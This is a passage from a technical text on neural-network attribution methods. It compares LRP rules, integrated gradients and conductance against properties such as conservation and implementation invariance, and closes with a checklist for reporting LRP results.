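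Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the data. One training run might produce the function 2·x1 and another 2·x2. Their predictions agree on all the data, but the correct attributions at (1, 1) are (2, 0) for the first and (0, 2) for the second. Implementation invariance does not apply, because the functions differ wherever x1 and x2 differ. This weakens the argument that the axiom protects explanations from chance differences between training runs. The axiom rules out different attributions for two implementations of the same function, but which function the network learns may also depend on chance.

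The theorem concerns a feature's overall importance in a model, so it does not cover a single LRP heatmap. It would apply to a ranking of features by the average size of their LRP scores over a dataset, if retrained networks disagree in the way it assumes. Caraker and colleagues found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the scores of at least 25 models and reporting ties between features that cannot be separated. They also incorrectly summarize Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, since integrated gradients has both.

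### Which property each use needs

Whether a failed property matters depends on what someone wants to do with the explanation.

| Use | Conservation | Input shift invariance | Implementation invariance | Sensitivity to later layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking pixels | not needed | needed, or a stated reference point | needed for common rewritings | needed if the question is about a class |
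| Decomposing a score | needed, with the bias share listed | needed, or a stated reference point | needed | needed |
| Comparing two models | needed only to compare amounts | needed, or matching encodings and reference points | needed, or a shared standard form | needed |
| Locating components | needed in each layer | not needed above the first layer | not needed | needed |

Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of pixels, so the total relevance doesn't matter for a ranking. Deletion tests are suitable for evaluating rankings because they also depend only on the order. A heatmap that looks the same for every class may still be good enough for finding the object in a picture, but it can't explain why the network's output was "sphere" and not "cube". For an important decision, checking whether the output responds to changes in the highest-ranked pixels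 is worthwhile, since the z+ rule can rank an irrelevant feature first.

Someone who asks for a breakdown of an insurance premium needs correct amounts. If the network has biases, an LRP-0 breakdown should list the bias share as a separate item, because spreading it over the inputs would violate implementation invariance. Integrated gradients doesn't need this item, but it breaks down the difference between the person's premium and the premium at a chosen reference point. The z+ rule is a poor choice because it cannot show that a feature lowered the premium.

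A user who compares two models by their explanations can see a difference that does not exist or miss one that does. The z+ rule is prone to both errors because it lacks implementation invariance and responds little to later layers. Canonizing both models and using the same rules for both removes some false differences. Comparing two architectures also requires training each one several times, because retraining alone can change which of two correlated features a network uses.

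The computational view is right when the goal is to find which neurons are responsible for an output, because the answer depends on the implementation. For example, suppose the earlier network has a third input, so that y = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3), where the hidden activations are 2, 8 and 8 and the last two always cancel. LRP-0 gives the three neurons relevances of 2, 8 and −8. An equivalent network without the cancelling pair has only the first neuron, with a relevance of 2. The relevances should differ because the two networks contain different components.

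Gradient methods can also be used to answer this question. Sarpong and Commey describe conductance, which extends integrated gradients to hidden neurons by measuring how much of the output's change passes through each one. It also gives 2, 8 and −8 when the origin is the reference point. The z+ rule gives 0.4, 1.6 and 0, so the third neuron gets a score of zero even though switching it off would raise the output from 2 to 10.

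### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It covers the explained output, the reference point, the axioms that the method satisfies and the results of randomization tests, among other things. But it has no item for the propagation rule in each layer, although they name conservation rules among the choices that define a method. One of their tables also credits the standard LRP rules with implementation invariance, which the z+ and αβ rules lack. A report of an LRP result should therefore state these details explicitly:

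- The explained output, such as a logit, a probability or a difference between two logits, and the value that starts the backward pass.
- The rule in each layer, with its parameters, the size of any stabilizer and the treatment of empty pools. For a transformer, this includes the rules for attention weights, products and normalization.
- The treatment of biases: whether they count in the denominators, and whether their share is left out of the heatmap or spread over the inputs.
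- Any canonization, including which normalization layers were merged and which could not be.
- The reference point, or the root points that the rules imply, together with the encoding of the inputs, any subtracted means and the bounds used by the zB rule.
- The measured sum of the input scores, divided by the explained output and reported for many inputs. The bias share and the amount absorbed by stabilizers should appear separately.
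- Any changes made for display, such as taking absolute values, clipping or rescaling, because these can hide a wrong total or a reversed sign.

For the neuron ReLU(2x1 + x2 − 1) at (1, 1), a short entry could read: "The explained output is 2. The scores were computed with LRP-0, with the bias counted and no stabilizer. No layers were merged. The inputs are coded from 0 to 1, and the reference point is 0. The input scores are 2 and 1, and the bias share is −1. The input scores sum to 3, which is 1.5 times the output, and they were not rescaled."
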